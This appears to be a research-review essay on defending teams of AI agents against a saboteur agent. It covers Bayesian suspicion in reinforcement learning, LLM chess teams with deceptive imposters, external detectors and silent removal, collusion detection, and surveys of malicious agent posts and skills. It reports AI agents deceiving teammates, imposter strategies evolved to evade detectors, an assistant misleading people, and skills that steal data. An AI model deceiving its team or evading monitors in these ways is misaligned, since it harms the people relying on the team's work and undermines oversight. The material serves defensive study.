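
A shared goal doesn't completely remove the problem. If a player is sure that nobody else will hunt the stag, hunting a hare is still best for the group, so a team can get stuck hunting hares. Team members also have to know that they share a goal. The language models in the Stag Hunt experiment had no shared goal.

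Whether fear helps depends largely on how frightened players protect themselves. Buying antivirus software also protects the neighbours, but leaving a stag hunt to catch a hare ruins the hunt for everyone else. A suspicious agent on a chess team helps the team when it checks a teammate's claim against the board, but hurts the team when it ignores a good recommendation because of who made it.

### Learning whom to suspect

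So far, we have treated the chance of a saboteur as fixed. An agent that works with the same teammates for a while can do better by updating its beliefs as it watches them.

Suppose a team has four members. There is a 50% chance that it has no saboteur and a 12.5% chance that any particular member is the only one. An honest member knows that it isn't the saboteur, so the chance for each of its teammates is about 14%. One teammate then makes a strange move, which a saboteur would make 60% of the time and an honest agent 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that this teammate is the saboteur rises to 50%. A second strange move would raise it to 86%, whereas a normal second move would lower it to 31%.

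In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to act on beliefs like these. They used reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat a task many times and gradually adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The agents were small neural networks without language, so they had to judge their teammates by what they observed in the game.

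In each game, every agent has a fixed hidden type, either cooperative or adversarial. A policy trained to minimise the team's reward controls any adversarial agent. Li and colleagues allowed at most one adversarial agent per game and trained with the same odds as in the example above, so half of the training games had none.

They distinguish two ways of preparing for a saboteur. An agent can choose one strategy that works best on average over all the possible cases, or it can keep changing its behaviour as it learns which case it is in. Writing θ for who the saboteur is, if anyone, and *H* for everything the agent has seen and done so far, the two aims are:

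- planning from the initial odds: maximise Σ P(θ) × V(θ)
- adapting to the evidence: maximise Σ P(θ | *H*) × V(θ)

Here V(θ) is the team's expected reward if the saboteur does as much damage as possible. The strategy that works best on average may be a poor compromise, because it is too guarded for an honest team and not guarded enough against a saboteur. An adaptive agent can work closely with teammates who seem honest and protect itself from one who doesn't.

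Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the adaptive strategy eventually does at least as well as the fixed one against the most damaging saboteur. The proof relies on beliefs converging on the truth over time, so it provides little assurance in a short task or against an imposter that behaves perfectly until one decisive moment.

The agents can't use Bayes' rule exactly because they don't know how the others choose their actions. So Li and colleagues trained another neural network to estimate the types from what the agent had seen. The network could learn from the correct types during training, but in the tests the agents had only their own limited observations.

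### How well the learned suspicion worked

Li and colleagues tested the agents in three games. In the simplest, two agents have to choose the same action in some situations and different actions in others. In the second, four agents move around a grid and combine their strength to collect food. The third is a battle from the video game StarCraft II, in which four units fight three enemies and one of the four may be a saboteur. The saboteur can't attack its own side, but it can mislead the others by how it moves.

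The comparison included several existing methods:

- MADDPG and MAPPO train agents to cooperate without preparing them for saboteurs.
- M3DDPG prepares each agent for small, harmful changes in the actions of all the others.
- RMAAC prepares agents for errors in what they observe.
- EAR-MAPPO is the new method without the beliefs, so its agents plan from the initial odds.

A further group of agents knew the true types, which shows how well the method could do if its beliefs were always right.

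After training, Li and colleagues fixed the agents' behaviour and trained a new saboteur to exploit it. They repeated this for each team member and for five separately trained versions of each team. The adaptive agents scored close to the highest reward achievable under attack, which was 50 in the simple game, 1.0 in the food game and 20 in StarCraft. They did about as well as the agents that knew the true types and clearly better than the other methods.

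Without a saboteur, the adaptive agents performed about as well as MAPPO, so suspicion barely reduced their performance. This is partly because, during training, Li and colleagues saved a new version that resisted sabotage better only if cooperation hadn't worsened. A developer could choose between warnings in the same way.

In the StarCraft battles, a saboteur could do harm just by moving. In one battle, a saboteur walked away from the fight and two MADDPG or M3DDPG agents followed, leaving a single unit to face three enemies. In another, a saboteur advanced towards the enemy. Two damaged EAR-MAPPO units apparently took this as help arriving and retreated, which left a weaker teammate exposed. The adaptive agents kept working together, with healthy units shielding damaged ones and the team firing on one enemy at a time.

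Li and colleagues also tested agents that acted at random, agents with corrupted observations and saboteurs trained against other methods. Averaged over all attack types, the adaptive agents earned 5.8% more reward than the other methods in the simple game, 5.9% more in the food game and 25.5% more in StarCraft.

An agent could stop relying on a teammate that acted at random, without deciding whether the teammate was incompetent or malicious. The agent's beliefs also stayed private, so unlike a language model, it couldn't spread false suspicion by accusing others.

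A language model warned about an imposter also lacks the thousands of practice games from which these agents learned what sabotage looks like and how often to expect it. If only one team in a hundred had a saboteur, the two strange moves in the earlier example would raise the chance that the teammate was a saboteur to about 8%, not 86%. An agent trained to expect saboteurs in half of its games could therefore be far too suspicious where they are rare. Li and colleagues' agents still cooperated well when there was no saboteur, perhaps because their well-trained teammates rarely did anything that looked like sabotage.

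## Is detection better left to an outsider?

The agents that Li and colleagues trained kept their suspicions private. A team of language models can also keep suspicion out of its discussion by using an external detector, a separate model that reads the discussion without taking part and estimates who is an imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that teams should leave detection entirely to such a model. Their best result supports this, but they apparently didn't compare it with that of a properly matched undefended team, and they report no run without an imposter.

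### Judging and acting

When a team is warned that it may contain an imposter, each agent decides whom to distrust and how far to ignore them. An external detector can instead judge who the imposter is and report to the team, which still decides what to do. The detector can also act on its own judgment, for example by removing the agent it suspects.

Le Mercier and colleagues tried all three arrangements in chess, but not a fourth in which agents privately report their suspicions to an outsider who decides whether to act. That would keep accusations out of the discussion, but the agents would still be looking for an imposter while choosing a move.

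### How the detector works

The chess detector is a version of SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the model the chess agents run on. After the agents discuss their moves but before they vote, the detector reads the four opening analyses and one agent's later message. It estimates the probability that this agent is an imposter, then repeats the process for the other three. It flags any agent whose probability is above 50%.

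Le Mercier and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 22,104 labelled examples and tested it on 62 deceptive strategies that had evolved later to avoid detection. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most imposters and most of its accusations are correct. The model scored 0.616. A simple detector that looked at pairs of neighbouring words scored 0.99 on the earlier strategies but 0.02 on the later ones.

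A developer can readjust this model to a new strategy using 20 labelled examples, ten from imposters and ten from honest agents. This takes seconds because it changes only two small layers at the end of the model, which convert its representation of the text into a classification. Training repeatedly adapted these layers to one strategy at a time from 20 examples, and changed the rest of the model to make those adaptations more effective. Readjustment raised the average F1 on the 62 later strategies from 0.547 to 0.740. With ordinary training, the same model gained only 0.025 from readjustment.

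Somebody still has to find ten examples of the new deception. If the detector catches a strategy some of the time, a person can check its flags and use the correct ones as examples. If it never catches the strategy, there will be no examples until someone investigates the team's poor results.

### What happened when agents saw the scores

In one set of games, the detector's only role was to report to the team. Just before voting, each agent saw a probability for each of its three teammates, along with instructions to discount anyone flagged and to prefer the move supported by the analysts the detector rated trustworthy.

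On honest teams, nearly all the probabilities were close to zero. The median result of the unwarned team nevertheless fell from +198 to +93. Agents rarely mentioned the report in their reasoning, but those that did read a zero in five different ways:

- **No imposter:** 28% of the reasoning summaries that discussed the report took it as intended, as reassurance about a teammate's honesty.
- **Good at chess:** 29% took it as evidence of competence. One agent wrote that its teammates' "strong backing carries significant weight".
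- **A rating of the moves:** 15% thought the number described the quality of the suggested moves.
- **Guilty:** 10% read it backwards, as a label marking the teammate as an imposter.
- **It must be me:** on warned teams, 13% made the mistake described earlier and concluded that they were the imposter themselves.

The last mistake could affect how an agent played. On one warned team, Clara reasoned that it was probably the imposter, dropped the move it had been recommending and voted for the worst one available.

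The report also made agents less willing to disagree. When an honest agent on an unwarned team preferred the best move and the majority preferred another, it gave in at the vote in 22 of 26 cases (85%) with the report and 8 of 26 (31%) without it. The report's wording probably explains much of this. When the detector has flagged nobody, every analyst counts as trusted, so preferring the move that trusted analysts support means following the majority.

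However, these surrenders can't explain most of the drop from +198 to +93, because a lone dissenter would usually have lost the vote anyway. Le Mercier and colleagues sort the candidate moves into categories by quality. The team played nine moves from the worst category with the report and one without it, and these account for 71% of the difference in move quality. Across the warned and unwarned honest teams, 16 of the 17 moves from this category made with the report already had majority support before any agent saw it. Reports from earlier turns can't have influenced these moves either, because the agents don't remember earlier turns. The cause may be chance or a change in the underlying model, since Le Mercier and colleagues ran the original games in March and those with the report in September.

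Against the evolved imposters, the detector's report raised an unwarned team's median from -284.5 to +30.5. The report helped when it flagged the right agent, which happened in 34% of the imposter's turns. The team then adopted the imposter's bad advice only 4% of the time, compared with about 20% when the detector missed the imposter or there was no detector.

The average result improved much less than the median, from -58.9 to -28.4. Warned teams facing these imposters did worse with the report, with their median falling from +145 to +31.5. Some of that fall may be chance, but there is no sign that a team benefits from having both a warning and a report.

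Le Mercier and colleagues suggest several changes to the report, such as showing it only when it flags someone, dropping the advice to follow trusted analysts, and including the reader's own score. They haven't tested them, so the poor results may have more to do with this particular report than with reports in general.

### Removing the suspect silently

In silent removal, the detector excludes a flagged agent for the rest of the game without notifying the others. Teams defended this way finished at a median of +262, compared with +198 for teams that never had an imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues sensibly treat the two results as equivalent. An imposter that stays for the first part of a game shouldn't improve the team's play, so the difference is probably luck.

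The same detector, with the same threshold, brought the team only to +30.5 when it reported its scores to the agents instead of removing the suspect. With removal, the agents have no scores to interpret. A removed agent also stays out for good, whereas a report helps only on the turns when the detector flags the imposter. These games can't show how much each difference contributed. Removing a suspect for only one turn, or reporting earlier flags along with new ones, would help separate their effects.

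### How a detector that misses most turns can still work

Permanent removal needs only one correct flag per game. If the detector has a 34% chance of flagging the imposter on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one flag in *k* turns is

1 − 0.66^*k*

The chance of catching the imposter at least once is 71% after three turns, 95% after seven and more than 99.9% after 20. A detector that misses two-thirds of an imposter's turns could therefore catch it in almost every game.

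The detector did less well in the actual games. Le Mercier and colleagues report that it removed the imposter in 89% of games, after an average of seven decisions. With a 34% chance of removal per turn, the average wait would be about three turns. A constant chance of about 11% per turn would fit both figures better, because it gives a 90% chance of removal within 20 turns and an average wait of about seven turns in the games where removal happens.

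The turns aren't independent either, because an imposter keeps the same strategy for a whole game. Before readjustment, the detector had an F1 of 0 on several of the later strategies and 1 on several others. In an extreme case, a detector might always catch a third of strategies and never catch the rest. It would still flag about a third of the imposters' turns, but remove the imposter in only a third of games, however long they lasted. In one actual game, the imposter's probability never rose above 36%, so the detector never removed it.

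Repetition also increases the risk to honest agents. In 796 turns played by honest teams, the detector raised one false flag. At that rate, the chance of wrongly removing someone during a 20-turn game is

1 − (795/796)^20 ≈ 2.5%

One false flag is too few to estimate the false-flag rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7% per turn, which would mean a wrong removal in about 13% of games.

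A detector with a much higher false-alarm rate would be useless for this purpose. Le Mercier and colleagues asked the agents' own model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge one agent at a time. With ten labelled examples added to its prompt, it caught 99.6% of imposters but still flagged 6.4% of honest agents. If these errors were independent, it would remove at least one of three honest agents in about 98% of 20-turn games. The small detector flagged none of the 720 honest agents in the same sample and caught 86.7% of the imposters, although it had trained on about three-quarters of the imposters' strategies.

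### Gaps in the evidence for removal

The comparison between +262 and -284.5 may not be fair. Removing an agent for a whole game makes sense only if the same agent is the imposter throughout, so the removal games presumably had one fixed imposter. In the undefended games, a randomly chosen agent became the imposter on each turn. A fixed imposter may do more or less damage than a changing one, and may be easier or harder to detect. Comparing removal with the report has the same weakness, because the imposter also changed every turn in the games with the report. Running the same games with a fixed imposter and no detector would show how much removal recovers.

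The number of games behind the 89% removal rate is also unclear. The paper gives 20 games for every condition, but 89% of 20 is 17.8. It also mentions that the imposter survived in only one game, which fits eight removals in nine games. If the rate comes from only nine games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to over 99%. The paper doesn't specify whether the median of +262 comes from the same nine games or from all 20.

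Le Mercier and colleagues apparently never tested silent removal on a team without an imposter, but the false-flag rate allows a rough estimate of how much it would harm one. A silent detector affects an honest team's game only if it removes someone. Suppose a wrong removal lowers the team's result by 107 centipawns, the drop in the median when a much weaker player replaced one agent. With a 2.5% chance of a wrong removal, the average loss would be about 3 centipawns per game, or 14 if the chance were 13%. Both are far below the roughly 150 centipawns that honest teams lost when warned, because a warning affects every game.

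This estimate is less certain after the first removal. In the removal games, the detector expelled one honest agent after it had already removed the imposter. It was then reading discussions between three agents, although it had trained only on groups of four. Wrongly removing an agent from an honest team would also leave three agents, which could lead to a second wrong removal. A developer who knows that there is at most one imposter could prevent this by limiting the detector to one removal.

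Readjusting the detector could also make it flag more honest messages. Le Mercier and colleagues used the original version in all the live games. When they tested the readjusted version on data with one imposter message for every 75 honest ones, the share of imposters it caught rose from 48% to 69%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 82% to 36%. Correcting for the rarity of imposters raised the share of correct flags to 75% but cut the share of imposters caught to 30%, below the original 48%. They recommend using ordinary honest messages to choose a stricter threshold, but no one has tested that in live games. Until someone does, readjustment could make silent removal considerably more dangerous for honest agents.

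Chess also suits silent removal unusually well. Any three of the agents can choose a move, whereas a programming team might lose its only tester. The chess agents can't notice that a colleague has disappeared, because they don't remember previous turns. Agents with lasting memory would probably notice and might wonder why.

Whoever planted the imposter can also see that it was removed. They learn that the strategy failed but not what gave it away, whereas an imposter in a warned team can read every accusation and the reasons for it. An attacker with many attempts could still learn to avoid the detector.

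### Watching a team of people and an AI

An outsider can also watch a team that includes people. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records of 25 trivia teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. The assistant suggested answers but sent no messages, and the people decided how much to trust each teammate. The assistant was helpful for the first ten rounds, then tried to mislead the team for the last 15, sometimes giving good answers to keep its teammates' trust.

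Musaffar and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to judge from these records whether the assistant was malicious. Given ten rounds at a time, GPT-4.1 was right 81% of the time and o3 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did no better than chance.

Every model without extra training judged the assistant harmless from a single round, even though the prompt asked the models to look for sabotage. Telling a model to look for an enemy therefore doesn't always make it suspicious, although chess agents that had been warned were too suspicious.

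Musaffar and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 50 labelled rounds. It caught every malicious round but also flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. To reduce false alarms, they counted the assistant as malicious only after several flagged rounds. Accuracy peaked at about 78% when they required three.

Even that threshold would give an honest assistant little protection over a long task. If the false flags were independent, the assistant would have a 26% chance of collecting three in ten rounds and an 85% chance in 25. Repeated checks work for the chess detector because it rarely flags an honest agent. With a false-alarm rate of 17.8%, they would eventually mislabel almost every honest agent as an imposter, unless the required number of flags increased with the length of the task.

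The paper is also inconsistent about what the observer could see. It says the models had no access to the correct answers, but the printed prompt lists the correct option for each round. A model with that information could check how often the assistant was wrong, which is easier than recognising bad intentions from behaviour. Since the models judged only recorded games, the study can't show whether acting on their verdicts would have helped the teams.

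### Watching who supports whom

Two imposters working together can leave traces that neither would leave alone. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, describe a system that looks for such groups. A separate auditor labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning one or giving information, and builds a map of the team's relationships. It then looks for three patterns:

- a group whose members keep endorsing each other and attack anyone who disagrees
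- several agents concentrating their criticism on one victim, whose support collapses
- a close group that rejects whatever outsiders suggest

These patterns only make an agent a suspect. The system then gives it multiple-choice questions designed as bait, with answers that range from harmless to malicious. It selects the questions that best separated honest from malicious agents in simulations where their identities were known. If an agent fails this test, the system permanently blocks its messages to the rest of the team.

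Tao and colleagues tested this on teams of five with two colluding imposters and reported detection accuracy of up to 88%. That figure alone doesn't show how often the system silenced honest agents, because accuracy combines false accusations with missed imposters.

Honest agents could easily match the first pattern. In the original chess games, teams with no imposter and no warning agreed unanimously before the vote in 85% of turns. A majority that corrects a mistaken colleague also supports its own members and questions a dissenter. The bait questions should clear most agents that merely agree with each other, but a weak honest agent might choose a bad answer by mistake.

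Le Mercier and colleagues argue that maps of who talks to whom add nothing in a team of four where everyone reads everything, so detectors that use such maps must rely on the text. Their text-based substitutes for these detectors scored only about 0.5 on the later strategies and barely improved with 20 new examples. But the substitutes didn't record which agents supported or questioned each other, so we can't infer much from this result about the auditor in *GroupGuard*. That auditor would have little evidence to use in the chess games, where a lone imposter has no partner to endorse it.

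## How likely must an imposter be for a warning to pay?

In the chess experiment, warning every team would have done more good than harm on average only if at least a quarter to a half of the teams contained an imposter. The range is wide because the answer depends on how the games are scored, and with only 20 games per condition, luck could have a large effect on the results. Surveys from 2026 mostly found malicious posts and add-ons to be much rarer than that, but they didn't measure how many teams contain an imposter.

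### The break-even rule

Suppose a fraction *p* of teams contains an imposter. As before, U and W are the average scores of unwarned and warned teams, with a subscript 0 for no imposter and 1 for an imposter. Across all teams, the averages are

unwarned: (1 − *p*)U₀ + *p*U₁

warned: (1 − *p*)W₀ + *p*W₁

Write *c* for the cost of suspicion, U₀ − W₀, and *b* for the benefit, W₁ − U₁. Subtracting the unwarned average from the warned one gives

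average gain from warning = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The gain is positive when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Collecting the terms in *p* turns this into

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *b*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the invented example at the start, honest teams solved 8 fewer problems with the warning and teams under attack solved 20 more, so the warning breaks even when the probability of an imposter is 8/28, or 29%. If only one team in ten had an imposter, then averaged over all teams, the warning would gain 2 problems from teams under attack and lose 7.2 from the others.

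A warning is worth giving if the probability of an imposter is above a threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the warning's harm to honest teams to its benefit under attack. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 10%. A warning that helps under attack without harming honest teams is always worth giving, and one that harms honest teams without helping under attack never is.

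### The threshold in chess and elsewhere

Le Mercier and colleagues don't calculate a break-even probability, so the thresholds below come from applying the rule to their published scores. Without an imposter, unwarned teams finished at an average of +270.7 centipawns and warned teams at +159.2. The warning raised the average from −89.9 to +161.5 against early imposters, and from −58.9 to +246.3 against evolved ones.

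| Measure | Cost | Benefit: early / evolved imposter | Break-even: early / evolved imposter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 111.5 | 251.4 / 305.2 | 31% / 27% |
| Median final score | 151.5 | 188 / 429.5 | 45% / 26% |
| Average loss per move | 6.8 | 6.2 / 8.4 | 52% / 45% |

The rule needs averages because a developer who runs many teams gets a mixture of honest teams and teams under attack, and the average of a mixture follows from the averages of its parts. The medians of the parts don't determine the median of the mixture. Suppose three games finish at 0, 0 and 90, and three others all finish at 60. The medians of the two groups are 0 and 60, but the median of all six games is 60, not the midpoint of 30. The averages of the two groups are 30 and 60, and the average of all six games is 45, which is the midpoint.

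A few lopsided games have a large effect on an average, so a developer who cares only about winning should score each game as a win, draw or loss before averaging.

The loss per move is how far the team's choice fell short of the best move on offer. This measure gives a higher threshold mainly because it makes the benefit of a warning look smaller. Against early imposters, an improvement of 6.2 centipawns a move adds up to about 124 over 20 moves, only half of the difference in average final scores. Much of the rest presumably came from the opponent's mistakes, which a good position can encourage but which also involve luck.

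Le Mercier and colleagues don't give margins of error for these final scores, but another comparison gives a rough idea of their size. Unwarned teams averaged 278.5 centipawns more than a single agent playing the same openings, with a p-value of 0.033. That implies a margin of error of around 250 centipawns either way. If the comparisons in the table are equally noisy, the warning could have lowered honest teams' scores by over 350 centipawns or raised them by over 100.

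The estimates of loss per move are no more certain. Le Mercier and colleagues report margins of error of 12 to 17 centipawns per move for four similar comparisons, while the costs and benefits in the last row of the table are all below 9. By this measure, the warning may have had no effect on play.

The benefits also come from imperfectly matched imposters, and the 27% figure combines a cost measured in March with a benefit measured in September, and the underlying model may have changed in between. I would treat "somewhere around a third" as a starting guess for chess, not as a threshold to build into a product.

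The threshold is very different in other tasks. In the programming tests by Huang and colleagues, telling agents to challenge each other's work lowered one team's score by 1.6 percentage points when every agent was honest and raised it by 27.4 when one was an imposter, so the threshold is about 6%. In the Stag Hunt of El Mir and colleagues, players who had a restricted view and knew about it scored 5.7 fewer points a round without an imposter and around 1 more with one, so the threshold is about 85%.

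### When sabotage is far worse than mediocre work

So far, a centipawn lost to sabotage has counted the same as one lost to suspicion. Suppose instead that a team handles a company's payments, and the owner considers a loss from sabotage ten times as bad as an equal loss from slow or mediocre work. The benefit then counts tenfold:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + 10*b*)

With the average final scores from chess, the threshold falls from 31% to 4% for early imposters and from 27% to just under 4% for evolved ones. If only one team in a hundred had an imposter, a loss from sabotage would have to count about 44 times as much for the warning to be worthwhile against early imposters, and 36 times as much against evolved ones.

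This calculation assumes that the warning reduces the serious harm as much as it reduces the average loss, which may not be true. If a single fraudulent payment would ruin the company, the owner should care about the chance that the imposter succeeds even once. In chess, early imposters that argued for an inferior move persuaded unwarned teams in 15.2% of turns and warned teams in 10.4%. For evolved imposters, the figures were 19.7% and 17.5%.

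An early imposter that made 20 independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once 96% of the time without the warning and 89% with it. For an evolved imposter, the figures would be 99% without the warning and 98% with it. So the worse a single success would be, the less sense it makes to rely on a warning like this one, however much weight the owner gives to sabotage.

### Adding the cost of tokens

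Warned honest teams used an average of 21,077 tokens per turn, 19% more than unwarned ones. Over a 20-turn game, that adds about 68,000 tokens. At the Gemini list prices that Le Mercier and colleagues quote, the extra tokens would cost between 14 and 81 cents, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

The warning also increased token use when there was an imposter, by 26% with early imposters and 12% with evolved ones. If the extra tokens are worth *t* points in every game, they add *t* to the cost and take *t* off the benefit, so the rule becomes

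*p* > (*c* + *t*) ÷ (*c* + *b*)

If a developer counts the extra tokens as a loss of 10 centipawns a game, the threshold for early imposters rises from 31% to 33%. Tokens matter much more when a warning has little effect on the work itself. If the loss from tokens is greater than the warning's benefit, the warning isn't worthwhile even when every team has an imposter.

### How common are malicious agents?

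Two public services for AI agents attracted many attackers in 2026. Moltbook is a social network where agents post and reply to each other under their owners' instructions. ClawHub is a repository of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular task.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from January and February. The model labelled 1.48% of them as explicitly malicious, such as posts that tried to steal passwords or get other agents to run harmful commands. Including insults and manipulative rhetoric raises the share to 18.28%.

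Neither figure can be read as a share of agents, because a few accounts can post a great deal. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious content in its sample of Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted agents instead, and found that 13.7% of 27,269 showed signs of coordination, such as matching names or duplicate posts. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency instruction 2,411 times. But coordinated agents may belong to one owner, who may have no bad intentions.

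Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary even more widely. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, cites an audit by Koi Security that found 12%. The paper's own snapshot from the end of May shows a much lower rate, based on the repository's automated verdicts.

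Three other studies also found low rates. *ClawdPwned* audited ClawHub for likely malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered several repositories and confirmed suspicious skills by checking their behaviour. In *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers reviewed 620 skills that the study's detector had flagged across seven repositories.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
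|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Part of the difference comes from a burst of attacks in ClawHub's first weeks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an investigation that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill.

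The low figures probably miss some malicious skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human reviewers on a small set of skills. The scanners caught only 22% to 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, a broader category than malicious skills. Unit 42 also found five malicious skills that were still available after ClawHub introduced automatic screening. On the other hand, many of the other 25,504 skills that the repository labelled "suspicious" may be harmless tools that need powerful permissions.

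### From malicious add-ons to imposters

The share of malicious skills is not the chance that a team has an imposter. For one thing, a team may use many skills. Suppose 0.3% of skills are malicious and each of four agents installs ten at random. The chance that the team has at least one malicious skill is

1 − 0.997^40 ≈ 11%

If all four agents use the same ten skills, as copies of one agent might, the chance is only 3%.

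People don't choose skills at random, either. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 10% of skills accounted for 47% of downloads. This concentration would protect users if popular skills were safer, but attackers in the early campaign imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts.

*MalSkills* confirmed 400 malicious skills, 89.8% of which involved data theft. An agent that leaks a password can still give its teammates good advice, so a warning to distrust that advice could do harm without stopping the theft.

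A few skills do corrupt an agent's advice. Unit 42 describes one, called money-radar, that was presented as a financial adviser and had agents recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. In a team, an agent with this skill could steer the others towards a bad choice. The agent would be misled rather than an imposter, but a warning might still help its teammates notice the bad advice.

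A company that writes all its agents' prompts and installs no outside skills faces a very different risk of imposters from one that lets strangers' agents join its teams. Estimating *p* for either would require records of how many teams ran and how many contained an imposter, which these surveys don't provide. For now, I see little reason to think imposters are common enough in closed, carefully built teams to justify a permanent warning like the one in chess, unless sabotage would be many times worse than ordinary losses and the warning would prevent it.

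### Warning a team only after evidence appears

A developer doesn't have to decide once and for all. With a conditional warning, the team starts work unwarned, and the developer warns it only if the chance of an imposter rises above the threshold. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with an imposter ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

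The small chess detector flagged evolved imposters in 33.8% of their turns and raised one false flag in 796 turns by honest teams. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an imposter by about 270. If the false-flag rate were 0.7% per turn, the highest plausible rate, a flag would multiply the odds by only about 48.

| Chance of an imposter before the flag | After one flag, at the observed false-flag rate | After one flag, at a 0.7% false-flag rate |
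|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | 73% | 33% |
| 10% | 97% | 84% |

If one team in a hundred has an imposter, a single flag raises the probability of an imposter above the chess threshold of 27% to 31% for average final scores, though only just at the higher false-flag rate. A single flag isn't enough if only one team in a thousand has an imposter.

A flag is much weaker evidence when the judge is worse at telling imposters from honest agents. The agents' own model, judging one agent at a time, caught 86.7% of imposters but also flagged 11.1% of honest agents. If its errors were independent, it would flag someone in 91% of turns with an imposter and 38% of turns without one. One flag would then raise the chance that an imposter is present from 1% to only 2.4%.

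Turns without a flag should lower suspicion. If turns were independent, five in a row without a flag from the small detector would reduce a 10% chance of an imposter to 1.4%. But if the detector always caught a third of strategies and never caught the rest, the chance would fall only to about 7%, however long the game lasted.

A rough calculation suggests how much waiting for evidence could help. In the silent-removal games, the detector caught the imposter 89% of the time, after seven decisions on average. A warning sent at that point would have about 13 of the 20 turns left in which to help. If the benefit against evolved imposters builds up evenly, it would average

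0.89 × 13/20 × 305.2 ≈ 177 centipawns

Honest teams would receive the warning by mistake in about 2.5% of games. Even if each mistaken warning lost them the full 111.5 centipawns, they would lose only 2.8 on average, and the break-even probability of an imposter would fall from 27% to about 2%. If mistakes occurred in 13% of games, the highest plausible figure, the break-even probability would be about 8%.

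This estimate assumes that a warning works as well halfway through a game as at the start. A developer with such an accurate detector could also remove the suspect silently, which would avoid alarming the remaining agents. Against evolved imposters, removal did about as well by average final score (+221.3) as the general warning (+246.3). A conditional warning seems more useful when there are signs of sabotage but no clear suspect, for example when a payment goes missing after several agents have approved it.

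### Giving agents the probability

The detector's report in the chess experiment is close to a warning that states a probability, since it gave each agent a figure for every teammate. The report lowered the average final score of unwarned honest teams by 267.2 centipawns and raised that of teams with evolved imposters by only 30.5. By that measure, an imposter must be more than 90% likely for the report to help on balance. By medians, the threshold would be 25%.

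Most of that apparent harm probably didn't come from the report. So two sets of 20 games can differ by more than twice the measured harm from the warning, for reasons that have little to do with what the agents read.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested two variants of the report against evolved imposters. The first dropped the advice to follow trusted analysts, and teams finished at a median of +0.5 centipawns, compared with +30.5 for the original report. The second added each teammate's highest probability so far in the game and kept any flag in place once it appeared. Teams that saw this version finished at a median of +46.5 and an average of +157.6, but the comparison with the original report is inexact because their imposter was the same agent all game.

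In both variants, agents saw a report on every turn, whether or not it flagged anyone, so neither variant was a conditional warning. Le Mercier and colleagues report no games in which honest teams used these variants, so we have no cost to put into the formula. The reports gave a separate probability for each teammate but never the probability that the team had an imposter at all, which an agent would need to judge whether suspicion was worthwhile.

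Li and colleagues' agents learned to adjust their caution sensibly as evidence came in, but only after long training. It is unclear whether a language model would respond as well to a sentence stating the odds of an imposter.
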